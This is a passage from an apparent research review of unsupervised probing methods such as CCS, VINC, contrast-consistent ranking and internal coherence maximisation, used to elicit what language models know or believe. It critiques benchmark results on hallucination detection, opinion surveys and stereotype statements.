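The re-analyses so far use questions with two fixed answers. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead tested CCS as one of 16 methods for detecting hallucinations, or false or unsupported statements in a model's own output. Their 17 datasets include general knowledge, summaries, mathematics and computer code. A separate model labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers.

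The benchmark uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is chance. The table gives averages over the datasets and includes two other methods. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and SAPLMA is a probe trained with labels.

| Model | CCS (%) | Perplexity (%) | SAPLMA (%) |
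|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57 | 66 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 73 | 78 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60 | 65 | 76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60 | 69 | 73 |

CCS did worse on average than perplexity, which needs no access to activations, on all four models. A larger model did not help much. On seven datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, CCS averaged 60% and SAPLMA 76%. CCS did well in some cases, such as simple arithmetic problems with Qwen3 14B, where it scored 89%, but it stayed between 51% and 55% on tasks in which a model chooses and calls software tools.

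These figures are not directly comparable with the 71% accuracy from 2022, because the measure and the task differ. CCS was designed to compare two opposite answers to the same question, but here it has to rank answers to different questions. Still, the benchmark gives little reason to expect CCS to work on newer models without adjustments, even on questions that have correct answers.

The scores are also slightly too high. Li and colleagues train the CCS probe without labels but use the training labels to decide which end of its direction means "hallucination". Their evaluation also chooses the orientation of each method's scores on the test set, so a useless method would average a little above 50%. The effect is negligible on the 1,964 test answers to general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. It is larger on one coding dataset with only 33 test answers, where random scores would average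 about 59% if ten of the answers were of one kind and 23 of the other.

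## Successor methods and what each repairs

Several successors to CCS each address a particular fault. Cluster normalisation tries to remove salient but irrelevant features, VINC makes the result depend less on wording, and contrast-consistent ranking allows more than two answers. Internal coherence maximisation searches for labels instead of a direction.

### Centring within groups of similar texts

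As in the four prompts about rent caps, ordinary centring does not remove the match between the answer and Alice's opinion. If we split the prompts by her opinion and centred each half separately, the match would disappear. In the half where she agrees, every "Agree" text has a match value of 1 and every "Disagree" text has a value of −1. Centring subtracts each set's average, so all the values become 0.

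A researcher usually doesn't know which feature to split by. Laurito and colleagues therefore let an algorithm find the groups:

1. For each contrast pair, average the two activations, (x⁺ + x⁻) / 2.
2. Sort these averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and doesn't need to know in advance how many there are.
3. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the "Agree" activations and the "Disagree" activations separately.
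4. Train CCS on the result, or take the top principal component of the differences.

The averaging in the first step is meant to protect the intended feature. A feature with opposite values in the two texts cancels out, so the clusters cannot form around it. A feature that both texts share, such as the sentence about Alice, remains in the average.

These are the accuracies on film-review sentiment with Mistral-7B, in per cent:

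| Planted feature | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Cluster normalisation recovers more than half of what CCS lost to the random words. It hardly helps the top principal component in the test with Alice's opinion. Results on five other models were mostly similar, with smaller gains for Alice's opinion than for random words, though on Phi-2 the method made the Alice results worse.

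The clustering method of Laurito and colleagues did not reduce the sensitivity of CCS to prompt wording. On the CommonClaim statements, it changed the accuracy of CCS by at most one percentage point with any of the three wordings. All the prompts with a given wording share the same instruction, so there is no distracting feature to cluster by. Laurito and colleagues also say that their method cannot separate what a model knows from what it simulates somebody else knowing.

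Later evidence is less favourable, even for planted opinions. Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on their maths questions with the professor's answer, and it did not appreciably improve either CCS or the top principal component. This is possibly because the professor names a different number each time, whereas Alice's opinion is always one of two fixed sentences. The pair averages may not form dense groups according to whether the professor's number belongs to the first solution.

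For opinions, the method also depends on the pair average containing no information about the intended feature, an assumption that Laurito and colleagues list as a limitation. If a model has a view on rent caps, that view is the same whichever answer follows, so the average could well contain it. If the clusters formed around that view, the method would delete the stance direction. The same could happen with the film reviews, since both texts in a pair contain the review, but the rise to 77% suggests that the clusters mostly formed around something else.

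Political statements have a more predictable problem. Left-wing and right-wing statements would probably form separate clusters, because their leaning is easy to recognise. If a model agrees with nine out of ten left-wing statements, centring within the left-wing cluster causes the same problem as an unbalanced dataset. It shrinks the gap between the two answers by 80% for those nine statements and widens it by 80% for the tenth. The remaining differences mostly reflect the model's departures from the party line. This might suit a researcher looking for them, but a model that followed the party line on everything would seem to have no stance.

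### Agreement across wordings

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed a follow-up to CCS called VINC, for variance, invariance and negative covariance. VINC requires a stance to stay the same when the question is rephrased. For example, a person who supports rent caps should still support them when asked in different words. A version called VINC-S adds optional supervision.

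VINC needs several wordings of each statement. It averages the "Agree" activations over all the wordings of a statement, does the same for the "Disagree" activations, and stacks the averages in two matrices, X̄⁺ and X̄⁻. It then looks for the direction w of length one that maximises

wᵀ (αA_var + βA_inv + γA_cons + σA_sup) w

where the Greek letters are weights chosen by the researcher. The four matrices reward different properties:

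- A_var = Cov(X̄⁺) + Cov(X̄⁻) rewards directions along which the statements differ strongly from one another.
- A_inv is minus the average covariance among the wordings of a single statement. It penalises directions along which rewording changes the projection.
- A_cons = −Cov(X̄⁺, X̄⁻) − Cov(X̄⁻, X̄⁺) rewards directions along which the two answers have opposite values.
- A_sup rewards directions that separate the average true text from the average false one. It requires labels, and setting σ to zero removes it.

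The solution is the combined matrix's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so the method needs no random starting point. Several other methods are special cases of this one. Weighting variance and consistency equally and dropping any other terms gives the top principal component of the differences, and the consistency term alone is essentially the matrix that Schouten and Bloem later used. The eigenvector's sign is still ambiguous, and EleutherAI used labelled examples to choose it.

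In the rent example, with all three label-free weights set to 1, political camp scores 18 for variance and 18 for consistency, and the model's own side scores 2 for each. Suppose every statement now has four wordings, and the model switches sides under one of them. Political camp's total stays at 36, because rewording a left-wing answer doesn't make it right-wing. For the model's own side, averaging over the wordings reduces variance and consistency to 0.5 each, and the invariance term subtracts 1.5, so the total falls from 4 to −0.5. The invariance term therefore penalizes a stance that changes with the wording, but not a stable feature such as political camp or the known views of landlords.

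EleutherAI tested VINC-S on Quirky Models, a benchmark of 12 tasks with models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". The team trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's. A good probe should still rank true statements above false ones there, although the model itself has learned to give wrong answers. The AUROC figures below are averages over all layers, using standardised prompts:

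| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference between the average true and false activations (labelled) | 0.630 |
| Top principal component of the differences | 0.611 |

The differences are small, but the pattern fits poorly with the original idea of CCS, which was to look for consistency between opposites. All the best settings included the variance term and left out the consistency term, which lowered performance when it was included, averaged over all layers. The team had suspected that the variance term was unprincipled and would not be useful. They wrote that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful", and found that labels helped no more than variance did.

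EleutherAI calls the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful because it produced no evidence that any of the methods generalised predictably better. The team acknowledges that the test was limited because the probes used activations from the answer token, while fine-tuning had trained the models to behave differently at the end of the prompt, before any answer. The team also thinks paraphrase invariance may work better in more capable models.

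### From yes or no to degrees of agreement

Opinions come in degrees, and surveys often measure them on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adapts CCS to rank a list of items. The method, contrast-consistent ranking (CCR), has three versions.

The pairwise version keeps the CCS loss but changes the question to a comparison between two items. For policy statements, the prompt would be "Is statement A more favourable to tenants than statement B?", followed by "Yes" or "No". Eight statements make 28 pairs, so a single list can supply a whole training set. However, the number of prompts grows with the square of the number of items, and the answers may be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

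In the pointwise version, the model reads each item only once, in a sentence such as "The size of China is", followed by a blank. A linear probe turns the activation at the blank into a score s between 0 and 1. The margin loss compares the scores of two items:

L_margin = min{max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m)}

with m set to 0.2. This simplifies to max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|), so the loss is zero as soon as the two scores are 0.2 apart, whichever is higher. Since every item has a single score, the order can't be circular. A variant called the triplet loss compares distances instead. It takes a third item, C, and requires its score to be clearly closer to one of the other two than to the other, with an extra term to stop C and its closer neighbour from ending up with the same score.

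The listwise version considers all the items at once. It has one direction θ but a whole series of constants, b₁ to b_K, which decrease from one rank to the next. The score σ(θ · x + b_k) should be 1 if the item's rank is at least k and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking of four items looks like this:

| Item | At least rank 1 | At least rank 2 | At least rank 3 | At least rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
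| Lowest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second lowest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second highest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Column total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The consistency part of the loss pushes the column totals towards 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the confidence part pushes every score towards 0 or 1.

Stoehr and colleagues tested CCR on six datasets. One covered factual rankings, such as countries by size, and another had 805 tasks that each involved ranking five customer reviews by stance. With the small models DeBERTa and GPT-2, CCR generally ranked items better than prompting the same model did. With the larger MPT-7B, the gap narrowed, and CCR did at least as well as prompting. On average, the version of CCR with the triplet loss did best.

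In their main comparisons, Stoehr and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same list. When they tested probes on new lists, the probes kept some of their ranking ability, especially between similar lists such as reviews, and CCR did nearly as well as probes trained with labels.

CCR inherits the sign ambiguity, so a list and its reverse count as the same answer. This makes the accuracies look better than they are. If one picks the better direction separately for each list, a random order of five reviews gets 66% of the pairs right on average.

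It also has the problem behind Farquhar and colleagues' theorems. Five items with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have a margin loss of zero in any of the 120 possible orders. The triplet and listwise losses are also the same for every order, because they depend only on the set of scores. Again, training must favour whichever order corresponds to a salient direction. The pointwise and listwise versions also lack the protection that contrast pairs provide against shared features such as topic and length. Separate items differ in both, so training could order them by either.

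Stoehr and colleagues reply that the salience problem affects CCR less, because they mainly want good predictions on ranking tasks and tested their probes on unseen tasks. That is a fair answer for reviews, where star ratings are available to check the ranking. A researcher who used CCR to rank policy statements by how strongly a model agrees with them would have no such ratings, and the ranking might instead run from left-wing to right-wing.

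### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the method proposed in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, addresses the salience problem by asking for more than consistency between opposites. It assigns a label, "True" or "False", to every statement in a dataset and scores the whole set:

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − (number of contradictions)

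P is the probability that the language model gives to label yᵢ after reading the other statements with their labels. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high if the labels seem to follow a single concept. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right. These rules mainly prevent the trivial solution of giving every statement the same label.

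Suppose we label ten policy statements as a tenants' association would, and the model assigns each label a probability of 0.9 given the other nine. The log probabilities sum to 10 × ln 0.9, or about −1.1. A more idiosyncratic set of views, in which each label has a probability of 0.7, scores about −3.6, so ICM ranks the first set higher.

There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

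1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. Pick another statement and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current ones.
3. Fix any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by an amount D, keep it with probability exp(−D/T), where the "temperature" T falls from 10 towards 0.01 as the search goes on.

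The last rule lets the search escape from a bad start by accepting changes that make the result worse early on, but rarely later. The researchers then use the labels as examples in a prompt or to fine-tune the model.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* compares the fine-tuned models with CCS on three datasets. GSM8K asks whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, TruthfulQA whether an answer is true, and Alpaca which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. Accuracies are in per cent:

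| Dataset | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on human-provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

For Alpaca, the last column uses crowdworkers' judgements, which may be wrong. A scaled-up version of ICM also supplied the labels for training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, that assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels.

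ICM improves greatly on CCS, but each method had an advantage in the comparison. CCS used the best layer and sign, both chosen with the correct answers, while ICM fine-tuned a whole model instead of training only one direction.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, investigated why ICM works. They measured how much each method closed the performance gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correct ones. Examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of this gap, probably because they show the model what the task is and what format to use. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's own predictions as examples for the next round of predictions, closed 83 to 100% when it also removed contradictions between rounds. Neither method optimises mutual predictability directly, though bootstrapping may increase it as a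 side effect.

They also found that the TruthfulQA result depends on leaked answers. For that dataset, ICM's consistency rule gives two answers to the same question the same label exactly when their correct labels match. For example, the proposed answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government include London, Rome and Moscow. Under the rule, these answers must be all true or all false, and since they contradict one another, a model can easily work out that they are false. The 90.9% is therefore not a fair measure of label-free performance.

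Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the Alpaca result with the official code either. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without the correct answers couldn't measure this accuracy, so they wouldn't know when to stop the search.

For opinions, ICM may help most by fixing the sign ambiguity. The labels are ordinary words, so the model's understanding of "True" and "False" determines which is which. Starting the search with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, whereas a reversed direction would have got most answers wrong.

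ICM measures a model's understanding through its output probabilities. If a model has learned to give evasive or false answers about rent caps, its label probabilities may reflect the same evasion or falsehood. The experiments mostly avoid this problem by using pretrained models without assistant training. But labels from a pretrained model describe that model, and people usually want to know the assistant's opinions.

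One experiment tested ICM on a deliberately non-salient preference. The researchers generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", and labeled that one as better. They asked Llama 3.1 70B which poem was better without telling it the rule. As they expected, ICM did no better than random guessing, because nothing about poem quality suggests a rule about the sun.

This result confirms that ICM can't find a concept that the model doesn't associate with the question. It is less informative about hidden opinions, because the preference belonged to the experimenters and the model had no reason to share it. A more informative test would train a model to prefer poems about the sun and then check whether ICM finds the preference.

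Mutual predictability has the salience problem too. Shrivastava and colleagues built a linear probe on the same principle, and it performed about as well as CCS. They explain that in a probe, mutual predictability means separating the two groups by as wide a margin as possible, which is also what the confidence loss does. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. It treats ICM as a variant of a general procedure that uses the pretrained model as a prior, and proves that such a procedure succeeds when the prior closely approximates the process that generated the data. We can check whether this condition holds for maths problems, but for opinions, a pretrained model approximates what people write, so the most coherent labels should resemble a point of view common in text.

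### One model, many coherent sets of opinions

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, applied ICM to opinion surveys. They told the model which group's views to represent, such as people in Brazil or American Republicans, and used ICM to label survey questions. They then put the labelled questions in a prompt for the chat version of the same model, which predicted the group's most common answer to each new question.

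With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM labels worked about as well as real survey answers:

| Survey data | ICM labels (%) | Real survey answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA (13 countries) | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| OpinionQA (three US political affiliations) | 81.9 | 81.0 |

Mahbub and colleagues tested whether coherence mattered by randomly altering the ICM labels so that the same share was correct but the labels no longer fitted together. Accuracy fell by about eight points on both surveys. On GlobalOpinionQA, the incoherent labels were no better than having no examples.

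This is good evidence that a language model contains organised sets of opinions and that a search for coherence can retrieve them without labels. But the same model produced the opinions of Turks, Jordanians and Democrats, depending on which group the prompt named. If the prompt named no group, the search would still return a coherent set of labels, and we could not tell from its score whether they were the model's own views, those of one group, or a mixture.

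More coherent labels aren't always more accurate. ICM was least accurate for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. Mahbub and colleagues added four real survey answers for each country, chosen where the model was least certain, and ran the search again with those answers fixed. Accuracy for Nigeria rose from below 40% to 70%, even though the coherence score fell.

A related test presented two opposite answers to the model separately and checked that it accepted exactly one, which is the same requirement CCS places on a probe. On GlobalOpinionQA, the model given no examples often passed this test, but its answers about what each country thinks were still often wrong. Those errors could be detected because people in those countries had answered the survey, but researchers cannot survey the model's hidden opinions in the same way.

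### Stress tests of 2026

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, bootstrapping and several newer methods under conditions they expect in real use. Besides the planted opinions and the political statements from PolitiFact, they used Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments labeled for toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. As with the political statements, the methods could pick up a different distinction from the one in the prompt, even when the question was clearly worded.

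They also tried two remedies. One adds a little supervision by training a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, either alone or together with the CCS loss on the target questions. The other combines up to 256 directions, taken at random or from the top principal components, in the hope that one of them is right. The simplest method goes through the directions one by one and reverses any that disagrees with the running total on more than half of the examples.

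Combining principal components helped with the political statements but didn't work on Civil Comments, and no remedy was reliable across the tests. Canavan and colleagues also rescaled the directions so that those with high variance would not dominate the total. This made performance worse when the prompt included the professor's opinion, which fits EleutherAI's finding that variance is useful even though it has little to do with truth.

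Results with unbalanced training sets were more mixed than the arithmetic of centring suggests. CCS did much worse than on a balanced set when every maths solution in the training set was correct, but about as well or better when every solution was incorrect, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. On the sequences of computer commands, no label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75 when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

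The test closest to the study of opinions mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no correct answer, half typically liberal and half typically conservative in style. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores on maths and X is an equal mixture of the scores on maths and politics. The measure is near 1 if the political scores all cluster around the average maths score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every method without labels for the task itself stayed below 0.6, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. A probe's confidence is thus no sign that a question has an answer, or that the model has settled on one.

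CCS failed because it mostly learned to distinguish maths from politics. Canavan and colleagues report in their summary of the work that bootstrapping classified the maths answers well but ended up classifying all the liberal answers as correct.

This result could mean that Llama 3.1 70B has liberal opinions, but there are other possible explanations. Bootstrapping uses the labels from each round as examples for the next, so a slight initial lean can grow until it covers every statement. The model may also have only identified the liberal answers as a group and continued the pattern. To tell these explanations apart, one could start the procedure with a few conservative answers labelled as correct. If it then converged on the conservative answers, the result would reflect the starting labels and the model's knowledge of political camps, and would be weak evidence of which camp the model favours.

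## Tests on statements about values, groups and harm

The CCS losses assume that exactly one of two answers is right. Questions of opinion can break that assumption, because a model may have no view on rent caps, for example, or may reject both options.

### What the losses mean without a correct answer

If a model has no stance on rent caps, an accurate probe should assign a probability of 0.5 to both the "Agree" text and the "Disagree" text. The loss is then 0.25, all of it from the confidence term. This penalty makes sense for a factual question, where one answer is right and a well-informed model should favour it, but for an opinion it penalises the probe for being accurate when the model has no stance.

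Even a slight lean lowers the loss. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.01. Both pairs add up to one, so the consistency loss doesn't prevent training from turning a weak lean into a confident score by making θ longer. The objective therefore favours a definite stance on every statement.

Rejecting both options produces an even higher loss. Suppose we pair "The city should cap rents" with "The city should abolish all its rent rules". Someone who wants to keep the present rules would reject both. With scores of 0.1 and 0.1, the consistency loss is (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64 and the confidence loss is 0.01, for a total of 0.65. That is more than twice the loss for having no view, although the position is coherent, since two opposing statements can both be wrong. Appending "Agree" and "Disagree" to a single statement mostly avoids this problem. It can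 still arise because people often use "disagree" to mean that they support the other side, so a neutral person may reject both labels.

These penalties affect which direction training finds. If a model has firm views on 60 of 100 policy statements and none on the other 40, a probe that reported this accurately would have an average loss of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. A probe for political camp can assign a side to every answer, which brings its loss arbitrarily close to zero. Training would therefore favor political camp even if the model represented its own stance just as prominently. The accurate probe's disadvantage is largest for models that take the fewest positions. Claude Sonnet 5 took a strong position on only 4% of the public policy questions in the tests by Pradhan and colleagues. If we counted the rest as questions on which it has no view, an accurate probe would have a loss of 0.24.

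Models may also be less consistent about values than about facts. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) compared answers on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, with answers on uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. Chat models were much more consistent on the uncontroversial topics. Across questions on the same topic, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent when the topic was uncontroversial, while for GPT-4o the gap was only about 17%. The models were still at least as consistent as the human participants, and the study tested rewordings and related questions, not opposite answers. Even so, the results suggest that consistency is a weaker signal on the topics where people suspect hidden opinions.

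Fixing the sign, or deciding which end of the direction means agreement, is also harder. Joining two statements with "and" helps little if the model has no view on either. An offensive statement also stays offensive when joined to a harmless one, so a direction for offensiveness would pass this test as easily as one for disagreement.

### Polarity-aware CCS

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) trained CCS probes on stereotypes and other claims about social groups to find out whether a model might encode harmful beliefs even when its outputs look benign. This appears to be the only published test of CCS on such statements.

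Polarity-aware CCS (PA-CCS) uses matched pairs of statements, one harmful and one safe. For example, "Women are too emotional to lead" is paired with "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Each statement appears once with "Yes" after it and once with "No", so each pair produces four texts. An ordinary linear CCS probe, trained on the "Yes" and "No" versions after centring, gives each text a score. The safe statement's scores with "Yes" and "No" are s⁺ and s⁻, and the harmful statement's are h⁺ and h⁻.

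If a model accepts the safe statement and rejects the harmful one, s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺. In the version published in March 2026, Sadiekh and colleagues measure this with polar consistency:

PC = ½ [(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] · sign(s⁺ − h⁺) · sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

The part in square brackets is small when the scores match as they should. The two signs agree if the probe favours the same statement whether the last word is "Yes" or "No", and otherwise they make PC negative. The contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

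CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

Suppose the safe statement scores 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful one scores 0.11 and 0.89. Then

PC = ½ [(0.92 − 0.89)² + (0.08 − 0.11)²] ≈ 0.001

CI = 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 ≈ 0.17

Both signs are positive here, since 0.92 exceeds 0.11 and 0.89 exceeds 0.08. The first four rows of the table are simulated cases from the paper, and the last row adds a probe that gives every text 0.5:

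| Case | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear polarity | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Every score is 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

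The desired result is a PC just above zero together with a low CI. Neither number is enough by itself, because a completely indifferent probe has a PC of zero, and CI is lowest in the fourth row, where the scores make little sense.

Sadiekh and colleagues built three datasets. The mixed set has 622 pairs, some differing by a negation and others by a freer rewording. The "not" set has 625 pairs, which they say were built strictly by negation. The word "not" appears in 53% of its harmful statements and 48% of its safe ones, so a probe can't identify harm just by detecting the word. The third set is a control that replaces "not" with the meaningless token "ttt".

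They trained probes on every layer of 16 models, from a version of BERT with 110 million parameters to Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The list includes Llama 3 8B in its base and instruction-tuned forms, and several models tuned to detect hate speech. The final score for each statement is the usual CCS average, and Sadiekh and colleagues checked how often it separated harmful statements from safe ones on the mixed and "not" sets:

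| Models | Layers with at least 62.5% accuracy | Layers with at least 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 billion parameters | 19% | 1.6% |
| 2 billion parameters or more | 52.4% | 28% |

The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B did particularly well, with accuracy above 80%. In the larger models, PC differed by an average of only 0.03 between negated and reworded pairs, and CI by 0.07. Replacing "not" with "ttt" made a much larger difference, 0.27 for PC and 0.32 for CI. Fine-tuned models had higher accuracy and lower PC and CI than their base versions. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the method detects "truly encoded latent knowledge" and that instruction tuning makes a model's internal beliefs more coherent.

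### What the polarity scores leave open

PC and CI do not show which statement a model favours. If we swap the safe and harmful statements in the formulas, the squared terms change places, both signs flip and their product stays the same, and CI doesn't change either. A model that endorsed every stereotype in the dataset could therefore have the same scores as one that rejected them all, which is why the first two rows of the table look almost alike.

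CCS doesn't identify which end of the probe's direction means agreement, and without knowing that, we can't use accuracy to distinguish these models. In the second row, the final score is 0.14 for the safe statement and 0.91 for the harmful one. With a fixed sign, such a probe would get every pair wrong, yet Sadiekh and colleagues list its accuracy as at least 75%. They seem to count whichever labelling fits better, as Burns and colleagues did. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in LMs*, a talk on the project, Agarwal said the best layers give high confidence to safe prompts and low confidence to harmful ones, but the results fit the reverse equally well.

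In the same talk, Agarwal called the method "completely unsupervised". The loss uses no labels, but people decided which statements were harmful, and the accuracies depend on their labels. The main comparison also includes only results with an accuracy of at least 62.5%, a low threshold given that random directions averaged 64% in the tests by Fry and colleagues. Those tests used other datasets, so the figure may not carry over. Testing random directions on the harmful and safe statements would be easy and would show how much the training adds.

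Even in the good layers, the probe separates the statements less cleanly than in the simulated example. Among results with an accuracy of at least 75% in the larger models, the median CI was 0.41, which is closer to the 0.50 of a probe that scores every statement 0.5 than to the example's 0.17. If the scores were symmetric, with s⁺ = h⁻ = q and s⁻ = h⁺ = 1 − q, then CI would equal 2q(1 − q), and a CI of 0.41 would mean scores of about 0.71 and 0.29. The same CI could also come from a probe that separates some pairs sharply and scores others inconsistently.

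The control that replaces "not" with "ttt" is a sensible check, but only of sensitivity to negation. "Women are not suited for leadership roles" becomes "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles" and keeps the label "harmful", while its partner, "Women excel in leadership roles", remains "safe". A model that ignored "ttt" would read both as favourable to women, so any probe that depended on meaning would lose accuracy, whether it tracked agreement, offensiveness, tone or truth. The control therefore counts against the probe relying only on sentence structure, but does not rule out any of the other explanations.

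Sadiekh and colleagues also tried replacing "not" with other tokens, such as "moo", "432" and a row of slashes. Accuracy always fell in models that had separated the original statements well. But a DeBERTa model tuned on hate speech, which started with an accuracy of at least 75%, kept fairly stable PC and CI whatever the token. That stability fits poorly with their general claim that the scores of well-aligned models get worse when the negation is removed. A probe may be able to get good PC and CI values without responding much to what the sentence asserts.

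The effect of fine-tuning also has a simple alternative explanation. The fine-tuned models include Llama Guard, which Meta trained to flag unsafe content, and several hate-speech detectors. Training a model to recognise hateful statements should make them easier to separate from other statements in its activations, even if it doesn't change any beliefs the model may have about women or immigrants.

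### Endorsing a statement and recognising what it is

None of these results shows whether a probe detects that the model endorses a statement or only that it recognises the statement as offensive, negative in tone, or something most people would disapprove of. In each case, "No" fits the harmful statement and "Yes" fits the safe one, so all these features have opposite values in the two texts of a contrast pair and would give a low CCS loss. A probe could also track which of the two words a polite assistant would write next.

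The features can come apart if the statements are chosen for that purpose. The first two statements below come from PA-CCS, and the other two are additions:

| Statement | Tone | Widely disapproved of? | Would a fair-minded model agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are too emotional to lead. | Negative | Yes | No |
| Women are effective leaders in many fields. | Positive | No | Yes |
| Slavery caused immense suffering. | Negative | No | Yes |
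| Women have a natural gift for housework. | Positive | Yes | No |

The first two rows alone can't show which column a probe has learned. The last two rows would show whether it has learned tone. But the last two columns match in every row, because a model that shares ordinary moral views disagrees with what most people disapprove of. Telling those two columns apart requires a model that endorses something widely disapproved of, such as one that researchers have trained to believe a stereotype. If the probe still put the stereotype at the same end as before, it would be tracking disapproval.

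Changing the persona is an easier way to vary endorsement while keeping the statement fixed. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) trained probes on labeled, uncontroversial statements, some about truth and some about morality, without a persona. It then applied them to opposing political statements while the model played a liberal or a conservative. The paper hypothesized that the probes would classify a claim of massive voter fraud in the 2020 election as true under the conservative persona and false under the liberal one. A probe for offensive wording should give nearly the same output under both personas, since the words are the same.

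The same test would work for CCS. If a probe's output changed with the persona, the probe would be tracking the persona's endorsement, which is more than PA-CCS has shown. The test would still not show what the model endorses without a persona.

### Political statements

No published study seems to have trained CCS on political opinions and checked whether the direction it finds tracks the model's own stance. Canavan and colleagues came close with their tests on PolitiFact statements, but they tested whether a claim was left-wing or correct. In their natural experiment, Farquhar and colleagues looked for mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance. The other existing work uses the simpler label-free method, the top principal component.

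In the most relevant example, *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked it to reply "A" for support or "B" for opposition. They recorded the activation at the end of each prompt, just before the answer, and found the direction along which these activations varied most, without using contrast pairs.

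At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and its projection correlated at 0.892 with the model's preference for "support" over "oppose". No other component correlated above 0.3. This is a strong result for a label-free method, and it shows that a model's stance can be the most prominent feature when the model is prompted for it directly.

The method still relied on the model's answers. Lu and colleagues chose 134 of their 175 statements so that the model supported about as many as it opposed, and they used its "support" judgements to choose the direction's sign. This solves both the balance problem and the sign ambiguity in practice, but it means that the direction represents the model's stated opinions.

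Lu and colleagues have good evidence that the direction doesn't merely track the letter the model is about to write, which was a concern because "A" always meant support. When they asked for a rating from 0 to 9 instead, the new top component had a correlation of 0.761 with the original direction. They also added the direction to the model's activations in other tasks. This shifted the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

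The direction represents more than opinion, however. In a task about whether single words were positive or negative, projections onto the direction correlated at 0.964 with projections onto that task's own top component. In a task about whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, the correlation was 0.995. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents "what is good" and "what is true" along a shared axis, and they find similar results in seven other models.

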